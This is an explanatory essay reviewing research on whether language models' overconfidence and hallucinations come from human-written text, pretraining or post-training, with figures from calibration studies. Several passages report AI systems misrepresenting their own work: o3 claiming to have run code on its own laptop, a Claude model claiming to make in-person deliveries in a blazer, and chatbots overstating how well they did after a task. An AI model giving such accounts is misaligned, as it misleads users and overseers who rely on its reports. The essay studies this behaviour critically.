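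In 2023 this was a conjecture. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google. To find out what the model knew, they first asked it each factual question 170 times, using ten different prompts, and classed the fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. It never did for 36% of the questions. The classification seems sound, because even after further training the models answered no more than 3.2% of the unknown test questions correctly.

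They then trained copies of the model on equal-sized sets of sample answers with different shares of unknown facts. The models learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped when accuracy on separate questions peaked, the unknown facts did almost no harm, mainly because the model hadn't yet learned most of them. With longer training, accuracy fell. A model trained only on unknown facts got 37.5% of the test questions right when training stopped early, and 25.8% after 50 passes through the data. On questions that the base model had answered correctly with all ten prompts, its accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

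The relation was nearly linear. In the equation Gekhman and colleagues fitted, accuracy starts at 36.9%, rises by up to 7.3 percentage points as the model learns known examples, and falls by up to 8.3 points as it learns unknown ones. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question that were absent from the training set, though only by an estimated 3.0 points. For example, learning where obscure places are could make the model worse at naming the founders of organisations.

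These models answered every question, so lower accuracy means more false answers. Gekhman and colleagues think that the models learned a habit of answering without drawing on what they know. But training on new facts might also damage old ones. In another experiment relevant to this question, they took a training set that was half known and half unknown to the model, and replaced the unknown answers with "I don't know". The table shows the results per 100 test questions, calculated from their figures.

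| Training set | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True answers, stopped early | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0 |
| True answers, 50 passes | 38.8 | 61.2 | 0 |
| "I don't know" for unknown facts, stopped early | 36.3 | 22.4 | 41.3 |
| "I don't know" for unknown facts, 50 passes | 34.4 | 21.2 | 44.4 |

With the new labels, the model was right on 61.8% of the questions it attempted, however long the training lasted. This fits the idea of a learned habit, but it doesn't rule out damage to old facts, because a single phrase is far easier to learn than thousands of unrelated answers and learning it probably changes the model less. Either way, the new labels cut wrong answers by more than half, though the model also gave about 7 fewer right answers per 100 questions when training stopped early.

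In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied how language models answer unfamiliar questions. Their hypothesis resembles the birthday calculation. If a model can't learn the right answer to each unfamiliar sample question, it can still lower its loss by learning the one set of probabilities that best fits them all. They call this an intelligent "blind guess" and expect the model to use it whenever a new question is unfamiliar.

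They tested this on Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, with multiple-choice questions. In one training set, the answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In another, half were B and half were C. As the test questions became less familiar, the answers of the model trained on the first set approached an even spread, while those of the model trained on the second moved towards B and C. Each model had learned how to guess from the training questions it couldn't answer.

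The more informative experiment for the argument from human text used trivia questions and three training sets. A model trained only on true answers gave more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar. A model trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions increasingly gave that answer instead. A third model, trained on just as many "I don't know" answers placed at random, abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions. So a model learns when to abstain only if the expressions of uncertainty in its training data appear where the model itself lacks knowledge, and human authors had no way of arranging that.

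Kang and colleagues found the same pattern with reinforcement learning. A right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. The model guessed at unfamiliar questions when abstaining also lost 3 points, but abstained when doing so carried no penalty.

Later work mostly agrees and adds some detail on the mechanism. Gekhman and colleagues cite Ghosal and others (2024), who found that training on well-known facts makes a model more accurate than training on obscure ones. They also report that Meta's developers applied this lesson to Llama 3 by choosing sample answers consistent with what the model had learned in pretraining. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a finding by Sun and others that the words of a newly learned answer become more probable even in irrelevant contexts. This would produce false answers even if the model had no general habit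 of presenting guesses as fact. PaLM 2 and Llama 2 both date from 2023, and Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model on short answers, so their percentages may not apply to current assistants.

### False beliefs copied from text

In all the cases so far, the author was right and the model lacked the knowledge, but a model can also repeat an author's mistake. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) call a false answer an imitative falsehood if it is likely in the model's training text. They contrast this with a failure to learn, as when they asked GPT-3, OpenAI's main model at the time, to multiply 1241 by 123 and it gave 14812 (the answer is 152,643). No common misconception leads to that number. But when they asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3 answered that you get seven years of bad luck, which many people have written.

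A larger model should make fewer errors from lack of knowledge because it learns more facts, but more errors from imitation because it reproduces its training text, including superstitions, more faithfully. Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions that some people would answer falsely, and the largest models in each family were generally the least truthful. The best model was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant. They had discarded many questions that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, so 58% is a poor measure of the model's general truthfulness. The result also describes an earlier generation of models, most of which had only been pretrained.

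More accurate text would reduce imitative falsehoods, but it would not prevent the invented birthday, which could occur even if every text in the example were correct.

Some errors fit neither description. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between two similar scientists after reading a description that fits both, apart from one decisive fact. A description might say that a physicist did not formulate special relativity, which rules out Einstein in favour of Enrico Fermi, but a model may still answer "Einstein" because the theory and the name occur together so often. Across 2,925 questions, eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models were wrong 2.5% to 37% of the time when they had to reply with only a name. Many of these models answered correctly when asked about the decisive fact on its own, so they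 had the knowledge, and no author had misled them. Closing the author-model gap would therefore not remove these errors.

### From human characters to the assistant

The mechanisms above can produce overconfident answers even if none of the people who wrote the text were overconfident. The original argument also assumes that the assistant inherits overconfidence from people as a trait. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, explain how this could happen in *The Persona Selection Model*, and say that the general idea is not new.

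On their account, a model learns during pretraining to simulate many characters, because predicting a speech or a forum argument requires some representation of the person who wrote it. Post-training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant. Each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. If a model learns to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests, it may also start saying it wants to harm people, as a malicious programmer might. This doesn't happen if the prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, because complying with such a request isn't a sign of malice.

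The same reasoning applies to the Han Solo question. A confident answer that the model can't support could be evidence for a character who knows a lot about films or for one who bluffs, and neither character would say "I don't know".

Marks and colleagues cite Chen and others (2025), who found that certain patterns in the numbers a model computes internally correspond to traits, including "propensity to hallucinate". Strengthening a pattern produces the corresponding behaviour, and training data can make the pattern stronger or weaker. This is evidence that hallucination can behave like a trait, but not that the trait comes from overconfident human authors.

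Some false statements do look as if they came from a human character. OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer it would deliver products in person, and said it was wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. A person who wrote such things would usually be telling the truth. As in the lawyer's brief, they are false because a model wrote them.

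The account also distinguishes the character from the model that writes its lines. Lu and others (2025), whom Marks and colleagues cite, found that the Assistant's internal representation lies close to those of helpful, professional human characters. The model may lack the knowledge that a good professional would have. A novelist can write a convincing surgeon without having studied surgery, but will have to make up some of the details. The persona selection model therefore allows two explanations for overclaiming. The Assistant may have inherited human overconfidence, or it may be a competent character whose lines come from a less knowledgeable model.

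The theory also allows for errors that hardly any person would make, such as claiming that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Marks and colleagues attribute these to the model's limited ability to portray the character. That may be right, but it makes the theory hard to test on hallucinations, because one can attribute humanlike errors to the character and all others to the model's limits. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete the theory is.

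Documents about a character can also make an assistant hedge more. *Is Claude's genuine uncertainty performative?* quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which says the model often expressed doubt about its own experiences. When Anthropic estimated which training examples had influenced these outputs, it often found material about a model's uncertainty over its own consciousness. The company judged the hedging excessive and in some cases "overly performative". The model had learned to express doubt about one subject, which would not help it recognise when it doesn't know someone's birthday.

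## Does models' overconfidence trace back to human text?

Through the mechanisms described so far, a model could pick up overconfidence from human text, or something that looks like it, but this doesn't show that real models did. To find out, some researchers compare the confidence that models and people state, looking for shared habits. Others search a model's training data for the text that influenced its stated confidence. The comparisons are easier to make, but models and people can share a habit for different reasons.

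### Overconfident on hard questions, underconfident on easy ones

Xiong and others (2024) found that models tend to state confidence percentages that are too high. The figures usually fell between 80% and 100%, according to Xu and colleagues. Xiong's team suggested that the models may be imitating the way people express confidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) credits the team with an early version of this idea.

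In a more systematic comparison, Michael and colleagues gave eleven models five existing sets of questions and one new set, and asked for a probability with each answer. Five were reasoning models, which generate long working before they answer. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

The gap varied widely with difficulty, as it does in people. Some of the clearest differences came from 86 logic questions taken from the American law school admission test:

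| Model | Right | Average confidence | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.7% | 88.8% | +55.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 41.9% | 80.9% | +39.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.5% | 98.0% | +1.5 |
| GPT-o3 | 96.5% | 81.5% | −15.0 |

These models all answered the same questions. The two that scored low were very overconfident, and one of the two that scored high was underconfident. On question sets where nearly every model scored high, such as science trivia and reading comprehension, all the models except Llama 3.1 8B were underconfident.

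Ordinary question sets differ in subject and format as well as difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built a test, LifeEval, in which they could change the difficulty alone. A typical question says that an American man has lived to at least 25 and asks how old he will be when he dies. The model gives an age and the probability that it is within 5 years of the truth. Other versions allow an error of 1, 10 or 20 years, and the person's sex and minimum age also vary. Official life tables give the true probability that any such guess will be right, so the model's stated probability can be checked on each question without averaging over many answers.

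With a 1-year margin, the models' stated confidence averaged 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. With a 20-year margin, their stated confidence averaged 80.5%, and the true probability was 92.0%. Their confidence rose as the task got easier, but by much less than the true probability did.

The life tables are public, and some models may have memorised them. A Claude model that checked the written reasoning found strong signs of memorisation in 22% of the responses and weaker signs in another 27%. The pattern remained when Michael and colleagues excluded all of these responses.

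Xu and colleagues had earlier found a similar pattern in Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o. They gave the models questions in groups of ten, to match Moore and Healy's quizzes for people. The models' confidence changed even less with difficulty than people's did. Xu and colleagues took this as a sign that a different mechanism produces the pattern in models than in people.

### The same pattern without human text

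As in the earlier quiz example, a rough sense of difficulty is enough to produce this pattern, so a system can show it without having learned anything from people. Suppose a program that has never processed any text scores 40% on hard tests and 90% on easy ones, and it always estimates its score as halfway between the true score and the 65% average. It will predict 52.5% on hard tests and 77.5% on easy ones.

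With equal numbers of hard and easy tests, the program's average confidence exactly matches its average score. But with three hard tests for every easy one, its average score falls to 52.5% while its average confidence falls only to about 59%, so it looks overconfident overall even though the program hasn't changed. Michael and colleagues accept that hard test items explain part of the 9-point average gap in their own results. They add that a model may also lack relevant knowledge without having any sign that it is missing.

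Some neural networks that don't generate text are overconfident too. Michael and colleagues cite Guo and others (2017), who found that modern networks are often poorly calibrated. Many of the networks they tested classified photographs, so they could not have learned overconfidence from human writing.

The LifeEval results also show that confidence varies among models trained on human text. The six models without extended reasoning stated 66.5% confidence on average and had a 52.8% chance of being right. The five reasoning models stated 53.5% and had a 54.2% chance. The correlation between stated confidence and the true probability was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the others. Memorised tables may have helped some of the reasoning models, but probably not Claude Sonnet 3.7, since only 1 of its 751 responses showed strong signs of using them. It stated 53.1% confidence and had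 a 54.5% chance of being right.

This difference would be hard to explain if human text determined how confident a model is, because all eleven models learned from such text. Pretraining may still have made all of them overconfident, and later training or the extra reasoning may then have corrected some of them on this task.

### Round numbers and borrowed characters

Rounding is better evidence that models imitate the way people state confidence. People who give a percentage usually choose a multiple of 5. If models' stated whole percentages were spread evenly, about a fifth would be multiples of 5. On LifeEval, the share was 91.4% for the models without extended reasoning and 61.1% for the reasoning models. Fewer than 1% of the token probabilities that Michael and colleagues examined were multiples of 5. A noisy estimate of accuracy wouldn't produce round numbers, so models most likely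 learned to round from text.

Older models show this pattern in an extreme form. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* tested models such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B on 2,487 questions in the style of American medical exams. All of them stated confidence above 80%, in multiples of 5, whether or not the answer was right. Their token probabilities varied more and were more often above 80% for right answers than for wrong ones, so the stated figures left out some of the information available inside the model.

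But rounding to 90% instead of 87% doesn't make a model overconfident. Claude Sonnet 4 rounded 98.8% of its LifeEval figures and was slightly underconfident, while Gemini 2.5 Flash rounded about half and was overconfident by 10 points. Connecting rounding with overconfidence would require showing that people write "90% sure" far more often than "40% sure", and that models reproduce those frequencies when they have little other information. That's plausible, but none of these comparisons tested it.

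Xu and colleagues found another sign of imitation when they told models to answer as someone else. The models stated more confidence as an "expert" and less as a "layman", but got about the same share of questions right. Llama 3 and Claude 3 also stated lower confidence when they answered as a woman, again with little change in accuracy. GPT-4o stated almost the same confidence whether it answered as a man or a woman.

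Noise can't explain these changes. The model had the same knowledge each time, so the new figures must reflect what it had learned about how such people talk, or how others describe them. This supports the previous section's idea that an assistant's confidence depends partly on the character it plays, but it doesn't show that the usual assistant character is overconfident because human authors were.

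The wording of a request can matter even more. Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 questions from SimpleQA. When it answered and stated its confidence together, it was right 31% of the time, but its stated confidence was 87%. When they first asked how many of the questions it could answer, and collected the answers separately, it predicted 25% and got 36% right, so it was underconfident instead. Xu and colleagues think generating an answer interferes with estimating confidence, though they say the mechanism is unclear.

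### Judging a finished task

*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) tested people and chatbots on the same tasks. Over ten weeks of the 2023–24 American football season, 502 people predicted the results of upcoming games and then estimated how many of their predictions would be right. ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Bard did the same.

| | Right | Estimated |
| --- | --- | --- |
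| People | 60.6% | 58.7% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 67.1% |
| Bard | 56.7% | 65.7% |

The people were slightly underconfident. ChatGPT was close to calibrated on average, and Bard's overconfidence fell just short of statistical significance. The chatbot samples are small because each chatbot made only one set of predictions a week, but the results still count against the idea that people and chatbots are always strongly overconfident.

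People and chatbots differed more after the tasks. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, written for Carnegie Mellon University, where the researchers work, reports that people tended to lower their estimates once they had tried a task. Trent Cash gives the example of someone who expects to get 18 questions right, gets 15, and afterwards guesses 16. The chatbots "tended, if anything, to get more overconfident". Gemini predicted that it would identify about 10 of 20 sketches in a drawing game, identified fewer than one on average, and afterwards estimated that it had identified 14.4.

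Cash and colleagues offer a possible reason. People can use the experience of doing a task as evidence of how well they are doing, for example when a name is slow to come to mind. They argue that chatbots almost certainly lack such evidence, although they can learn from text which kinds of tasks tend to be difficult. A training text may include someone's estimate of 16, but it mostly leaves out the struggle that led to it. A model could therefore learn what people say about their performance without learning to judge its own.

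Models also seem to do worse than people when they have to give a range. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) asked eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to estimate statistics such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious. The models' ranges should have contained the true value 95% of the time, but did so only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and its settings. Reasoning models did better on LifeEval, but more reasoning didn't consistently help here.

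In the experiments that Plous describes, people gave ranges that were supposed to contain the right answer 98% of the time, but the ranges missed it 32% of the time. The models' ranges only had to be 95% reliable, and they missed at least 56% of the time. But Hobor and colleagues didn't test people, and they chose statistics that don't appear word for word in published sources, so people might have done just as badly on those questions. If people would have done better, the models' extra overconfidence must have some cause besides faithful imitation.

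### Searching the training data

Developers of the best-known assistants don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't search it for the source of a model's stated confidence of "90%". The Allen Institute for AI does publish the data for its OLMo models. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (Xia, Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) uses these models to develop a tracing method called TracVC.

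Researchers ask a model a question, such as who escaped from Alcatraz, and record its answer. They then ask the model for a numerical probability that the answer is correct.

Next, they search the training data twice. One search uses the words of the question and answer, and its ten best matches are the content-related examples. The other uses the words of the request for a probability and the number the model gave, and its ten best matches are the confidence-related examples. These may contain the word "confidence" but have nothing to do with Alcatraz.

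The third step estimates how much each example influenced the stated number. In training, a piece of text pushes some of the model's internal numbers up and others down. The gradient records the direction and relative size of these pushes. If *g* is the gradient for a training example and *h* is the gradient for the whole exchange about Alcatraz, the influence score is their cosine similarity:

(*g* · *h*) / (‖*g*‖ ‖*h*‖)

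The score is 1 if training on each text would change the model's parameters in the same direction, 0 if the changes are unrelated, and −1 if they are opposite. A high score means training on the example would also have made the exchange more probable. Xia and colleagues calculate the gradients only for the numbers that represent words at the model's input, although these gradients also depend on the model's later layers.

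Finally, they compare every content-related example with every confidence-related one. With ten of each, there are 100 comparisons per question. If the content-related example scores higher in 60 and lower in 40, the content-over-confidence ratio is 60/40, or 1.5. They calculate the ratio over all 4,817 questions together, from five question sets.

| Model | Pretraining data | Post-training data | Combined | Comparisons won by content, combined |
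| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo2-13B | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 44% |
| OLMo2-7B | 1.12 | 1.72 | 1.42 | 59% |
| OLMo-7B | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.16 | 54% |

The last column follows from the combined ratios. For OLMo2-13B, examples about confidence had more estimated influence than examples about the subject on all five question sets. Xia and colleagues conclude that models may learn how to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified. But the two smaller models showed the opposite pattern. They suggest that larger models may be more sensitive to superficial patterns, but one 13B model and two 7B models are weak evidence for that.

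The method also gave conflicting results for OLMo2-13B. For more than half of the questions, the most influential example was a confidence-related text from pretraining, but the content-related examples had a higher average score. Xia and colleagues warn that relying on the single most influential example can be misleading, so they use the ratio.

They give several other cautions. The search matches words, so it can miss a relevant text that uses different ones, and ten examples is an arbitrary cut-off. One text can be about both the subject and confidence. They didn't compare their influence estimates with those from other methods, and they cite research showing that such estimates sometimes poorly predict the effect of retraining the model without an example. They call the method an initial step.

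As a check, Xia and colleagues recalculated the ratios after removing the stated probability from the exchange. The combined figures barely changed, from 0.78 to 0.75 for OLMo2-13B and from 1.42 to 1.41 for OLMo2-7B. They take this as evidence that the method is robust, but it may reveal a further problem. A method that explains why a model said "90%" should presumably depend on the "90%", and these scores may mostly reflect the question, the answer and the request.

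The ratio also doesn't measure overconfidence, because it doesn't depend on whether the model's stated probability was too high or whether the retrieved texts overclaimed. A text about Alcatraz can teach a model who escaped, but it may not teach the model how likely the model is to remember the name correctly. Texts about confidence should also have some influence, since a model has to learn from some text how people state probabilities. The results support the claim that training text shapes stated confidence, at least in one model, but they don't show that overconfidence comes from overconfident authors.

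### When the answer is the model's own

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues isolated one influence on stated confidence without searching any training data. They took multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test that covers 57 subjects, and presented each of the four options in turn as the answer. The assistant gave the answer in one version of the conversation, and the user gave it in the other. They then asked the model how confident it was that the answer was correct.

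Across six models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, confidence in an answer was higher when the assistant had supposedly given it. The average difference was 18 percentage points when the models stated a percentage, and 27 points when they chose a phrase such as "somewhat high". GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with differences of 11 and 22 points. The effect also appeared on questions without listed options.

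Only one of the four options can be right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. The totals averaged between 135% and 243% when the user gave the answers, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. They rose to between 198% and 315% when the assistant gave them.

This looks like the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues describe, in which a model treats its own guess as an expert's informed choice. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues give a similar explanation, that a model implicitly assumes it would have answered differently if it weren't confident. In the experiment, though, the researchers had put the answers in the assistant's turn themselves, including the wrong ones, and that placement was enough to make an answer seem more reliable to the model.

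That could come from human text, where people who answer questions usually know something about the subject. It could also come from post-training, where the assistant's sample answers are mostly right and users often make mistakes. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues made the comparison only with post-trained models.

They did test the base versions of the six models in another way, asking for confidence in each option without a chat format and measuring the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The gap was 39 points when the base models stated percentages, but 10 points when the researchers asked whether the answer was correct and used the probability of the word "true". So stated confidence was already poor before any post-training, even though the models' token probabilities matched accuracy much more closely.

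The base models' 39-point gap means they must have been overconfident about many of the options, as the argument from human text predicts. Underconfidence alone can't explain a gap that large. One option in four is correct, so a model that assigned 0% to every option would have a gap of only 25 points.

But a model that picked percentages at random would have a gap of about 31 points. The base models may have done badly because they had rarely seen the task in that form, rather than because they were copying overconfident people. After post-training, the gap for stated percentages was even larger, at 61 points in the ordinary chat format, so pretraining can't be the only cause.

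### The experiment that is missing

The most direct test would be to change the amount of hedging in the pretraining text, keep everything else the same, and see whether the model's confidence changes. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment, though some related work comes close.

*Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) added expressions of confidence to test statements. Adding "possibly" improved calibration fairly consistently, while phrases such as "I'm 0% confident" had smaller and more variable effects. In two Gemma models, adding "certainly" reduced overconfidence. So these expressions affect a model's probabilities, but not always in the direction their meaning suggests. The results don't show what a model would learn from training text that contained more of them.

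*It's All Training* (2026), from the company PleIAs and several universities, changes the pretraining text. The researchers generated questions and answers from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. In a fifth of the examples built to teach facts, the intended answer was a refusal, a correction or a hedge. They included these because a model that saw only confident answers would learn to always answer. They report that the resulting model stated facts more precisely than comparison models, partly because it avoided making things up about unfamiliar subjects.

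They also trained two models of the same design, one on ordinary Wikipedia text and the other on educational documents. But those texts differed from the generated set in their facts, format and amount of reasoning as well as in their hedging. The two models also needed a separate stage of post-training before they could answer multiple-choice questions properly. Any of these factors could have caused a difference in how often the models made things up.

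In a cleaner comparison from the same work, the researchers removed the written reasoning from the training examples but kept the questions and answers. The model's score on TruthfulQA fell by 9.1 points, while its recall of facts barely changed. The reasoning's symbols for certainty and uncertainty may have helped, but so may its logical steps and checks. Removing only the symbols would have shown whether they mattered.

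A proper test could use four versions of one body of text, all with the same facts in the same order:

- the original text
- the text with all its hedges removed
- the text with extra hedges added at random
- the text with the same number of extra hedges, placed where fact-checkers had found the claims to be unreliable

Researchers would train several models on each version, because results vary between training runs, and measure the models' token probabilities, their stated confidence and how often they answer. *It's All Training* used 600-million-parameter models, which suggests the experiment could be done at a small scale.

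If models learn overconfidence from the way people write, those trained without hedges should be the most overconfident, and those trained on the fact-checked version the least. If the main cause is instead that writers know facts the models haven't learned, all four groups should give made-up birthdays about equally often, because careful writers don't hedge about dates they have looked up. Giving every model the same post-training would show whether any difference between the groups remains afterward.

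## Does training after imitation make models more overconfident?

Nobody seems to have varied the hedging in a pretraining corpus. Researchers can much more easily measure calibration before and after post-training, because developers build each assistant from a base model. If the base model is well calibrated and the assistant isn't, human text can't be the whole cause of the assistant's overconfidence.

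The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) contains the best-known comparison of a model's calibration before and after post-training. OpenAI recorded the probability that GPT-4 gave to each of the letters A, B, C and D on some of MMLU's multiple-choice questions. It then grouped similar probabilities and checked how often the letters in each group were right. The base model's confidence generally matched its accuracy, but the match was much less close after post-training.

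The same post-training seems to have made GPT-4 more truthful. On TruthfulQA, the test built around common misconceptions, the base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, but the post-trained version did much better. OpenAI didn't check whether TruthfulQA questions were in the post-training data. So post-training may have removed some misconceptions copied from text while making the token probabilities a worse guide to accuracy.

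### Newer comparisons

Newer models show the same pattern as GPT-4. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues repeated the multiple-choice test on their six pairs of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. They also tested the post-trained models without the usual chat format, to see whether the format caused the overconfidence. The table shows the averages.

| Version | Right | Average gap between confidence and accuracy |
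| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 68.1% | 6.2 points |
| Post-trained, without chat format | 71.8% | 19.3 points |
| Post-trained, with chat format | 72.9% | 22.0 points |

Post-training caused most of the increase in overconfidence, and the chat format added a little. The increase varied widely between models. The overconfidence gap grew from 5.7 to 10.9 points in the larger Llama model, and from 6.2 to 42.1 points in the smaller Gemma model.

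The answer to a multiple-choice question is a single letter, but other answers can often be worded in several ways. If a user asks for the capital of France, a model can reply "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", and each wording has its own probability. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) therefore asked each question 50 times and grouped the replies by meaning. If 35 of the 50 replies mean Paris, the model's confidence in Paris is 70%. A model is calibrated in this sense if its most common answer is right on 70% of the questions where its confidence in that answer is 70%, and likewise at other confidence levels.

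They ran more than 650 evaluations on models with between half a billion and about 70 billion parameters, using trivia, hard factual questions and two sets of maths problems. Nearly all the base models, including those with fewer than a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered directly. Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

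*BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared base and post-trained versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 2. It measured confidence as the average probability of the words in an answer. All three post-trained models were worse calibrated than their base versions on trivia questions from TriviaQA.

They then ran the assistants' answers through the base models to see what probabilities those models gave the same words. The table shows the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the three models, in percentage points.

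| Question set | Using the assistant's probabilities | Using the base model's probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 20 | 4 |
| TriviaQA | 24 | 6 |
| WebQuestions | 40 | 18 |
| Natural Questions | 48 | 26 |
| SQuAD | 52 | 28 |

Both columns use the same answers, so wording and length can't explain the difference. Post-training must have raised the probabilities. But on the last three sets, the base models' probabilities were still far from the assistants' accuracy.

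Part of that remaining gap may come from the way Tan and colleagues measured confidence. Suppose a model writes "The capital of Australia is Sydney", giving 95% to each of the first five words and 30% to "Sydney". The average is 84%, even though the model gave just 30% to the word that answers the question. The base models were also scoring answers that another model had chosen, so the results don't show how well they judge their own answers.

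By contrast, *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) found that fine-tuning models that process images as well as text, including two versions of LLaVA, improved calibration on more datasets than it harmed. However, LLaVA is built on Vicuna, a language model already trained on conversations, so the versions tested before fine-tuning were not base models in the sense used here.

### Why imitation calibrates and rewards don't

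Pretraining calibrates token probabilities because any mismatch with the text raises the loss. Nakkiran and colleagues extend this explanation to the meaning of whole answers. If a model gives its most likely answer a probability of 70% on some group of questions but is right only 60% of the time, it could lower its loss by reducing the 70% to 60%. The model should learn such an adjustment during pretraining if it is easy to learn.

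Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They give only partial theoretical support for the claim that pretraining finds the easy adjustments. To make the adjustment, the model also has to detect, before it writes the first word, that it would give its most likely answer to this question 70% of the time. It doesn't need to detect whether that answer is right.

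This implies that calibration should suffer when a model reasons step by step through a maths problem, because the model usually can't predict its final answer at the start. In tests, calibration did suffer, but the base models became underconfident. For example, a model might give its most common answer in only 30 of 50 attempts, which counts as 60% confidence, even though its most common answer is almost always right. Post-trained models that reasoned step by step were underconfident on school maths and overconfident on competition problems. So post-training doesn't always produce overconfidence, at least by this measure.

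Reinforcement learning has a different objective. Suppose a question has two plausible answers, and on questions like it the first is right 60% of the time and the second 40%. Let *q* be the probability that the model gives the first answer. Imitation has the lowest loss when *q* is 60%. But if a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns nothing, the average reward is

0.6*q* + 0.4(1 − *q*) = 0.4 + 0.2*q*

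This is highest when *q* is 100%. The model would then always give the first answer, with a token probability of 100%, but be right 60% of the time, so its token probabilities would be overconfident by 40 points. It would still be right more often than a model that gave the two answers 60% and 40% of the time, which would be right 52% of the time. In practice, developers usually limit how far reinforcement learning can move a model from its starting point, so the effect should be less extreme.

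This calculation doesn't involve any human bias. It also suggests that imitating sample answers should harm calibration less than training on rewards or preferences, because imitation uses the same kind of loss as pretraining. Nakkiran and colleagues found this pattern in Mistral 7B. The base model and a version further trained only to imitate sample answers were better calibrated than a version also trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

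Tan and colleagues, however, found that all the post-training methods impaired calibration in Olmo 2, whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage. The two teams measured confidence differently and studied models with different training recipes, and either difference could explain the disagreement. It is therefore unclear how much the imitation stage impairs calibration.

### Calibrated models that always answer

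In these results, base models' probabilities are mostly about right when the models answer questions directly. This rules out a simple version of the argument from human text, in which the writers' overconfidence makes a base model's token probabilities too high.

But as the birthday example showed, a model can have calibrated probabilities and still answer every question. A user who asks a calibrated base model for a stranger's birthday can't tell from one answer that it is guessing, though this would be obvious if they asked 50 times and got about 47 different dates.

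A base model may also be unable to report its confidence accurately in words. As the previous section described, the base models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested stated poorly calibrated percentages, so post-training can't be the only reason for poor calibration.

An assistant that abstained properly would also have to depart from the frequencies in human text, which is why Kalai and colleagues expect a model that doesn't hallucinate to be poorly calibrated in the pretraining sense. (The next section covers the theorems behind this.) So some loss of calibration after post-training could be a sign of progress, but not the loss on MMLU, where a model has to pick one of four letters and being too sure of one has no benefit.

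Imitation could therefore explain assistants' habit of always answering, and perhaps some of their badly chosen percentages. It doesn't explain why their token probabilities are so much less accurate than those of the base models. Later training could add overconfidence, or fail to remove existing overconfidence, in at least two ways.

### What raters prefer

One way this training could make models more overconfident is through the people who judge their answers. Developers can't ask people to rate every output during training, so they collect pairs of answers and have raters choose the better one from each pair. They then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices, and use its scores in reinforcement learning.

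Suppose a rater has to choose between "The church was built in 1743" and "I think the church was built around 1743, but I'm not certain". The first answer is more useful if the date is right and the second is better if it's wrong, but a rater who doesn't check the date can't tell which is better. Choosing the first answer every time would train the reward model to score hedged answers lower, whether or not the facts are right.

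In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Zhou, Hwang and colleagues examined base models, post-trained models, reward models and the datasets of human choices used in post-training. They concluded that training on human feedback was a key source of overconfident language, and that raters were biased against expressions of uncertainty. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) hypothesizes that people are also more likely to believe a statement when it sounds assertive, which would affect their ratings of accuracy as well as their overall preferences.

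Zhou and colleagues also measured how nine GPT, Llama 2 and Claude models expressed confidence in 2023. The models rarely mentioned their confidence unless asked. When prompted to, they expressed certainty more often than doubt. Answers that expressed certainty were right only 53% of the time, though this was higher than the 32% for answers that expressed doubt.

In a separate experiment, 25 people saw the beginnings of answers to hard questions about capital cities and decided whether to rely on each answer or look it up. They relied on answers marked as certain nearly 90% of the time, and on plain statements, such as "The answer is...", about as often. When an answer began by expressing doubt, they chose to look it up about 90% of the time. This supports treating plain statements as confident ones.

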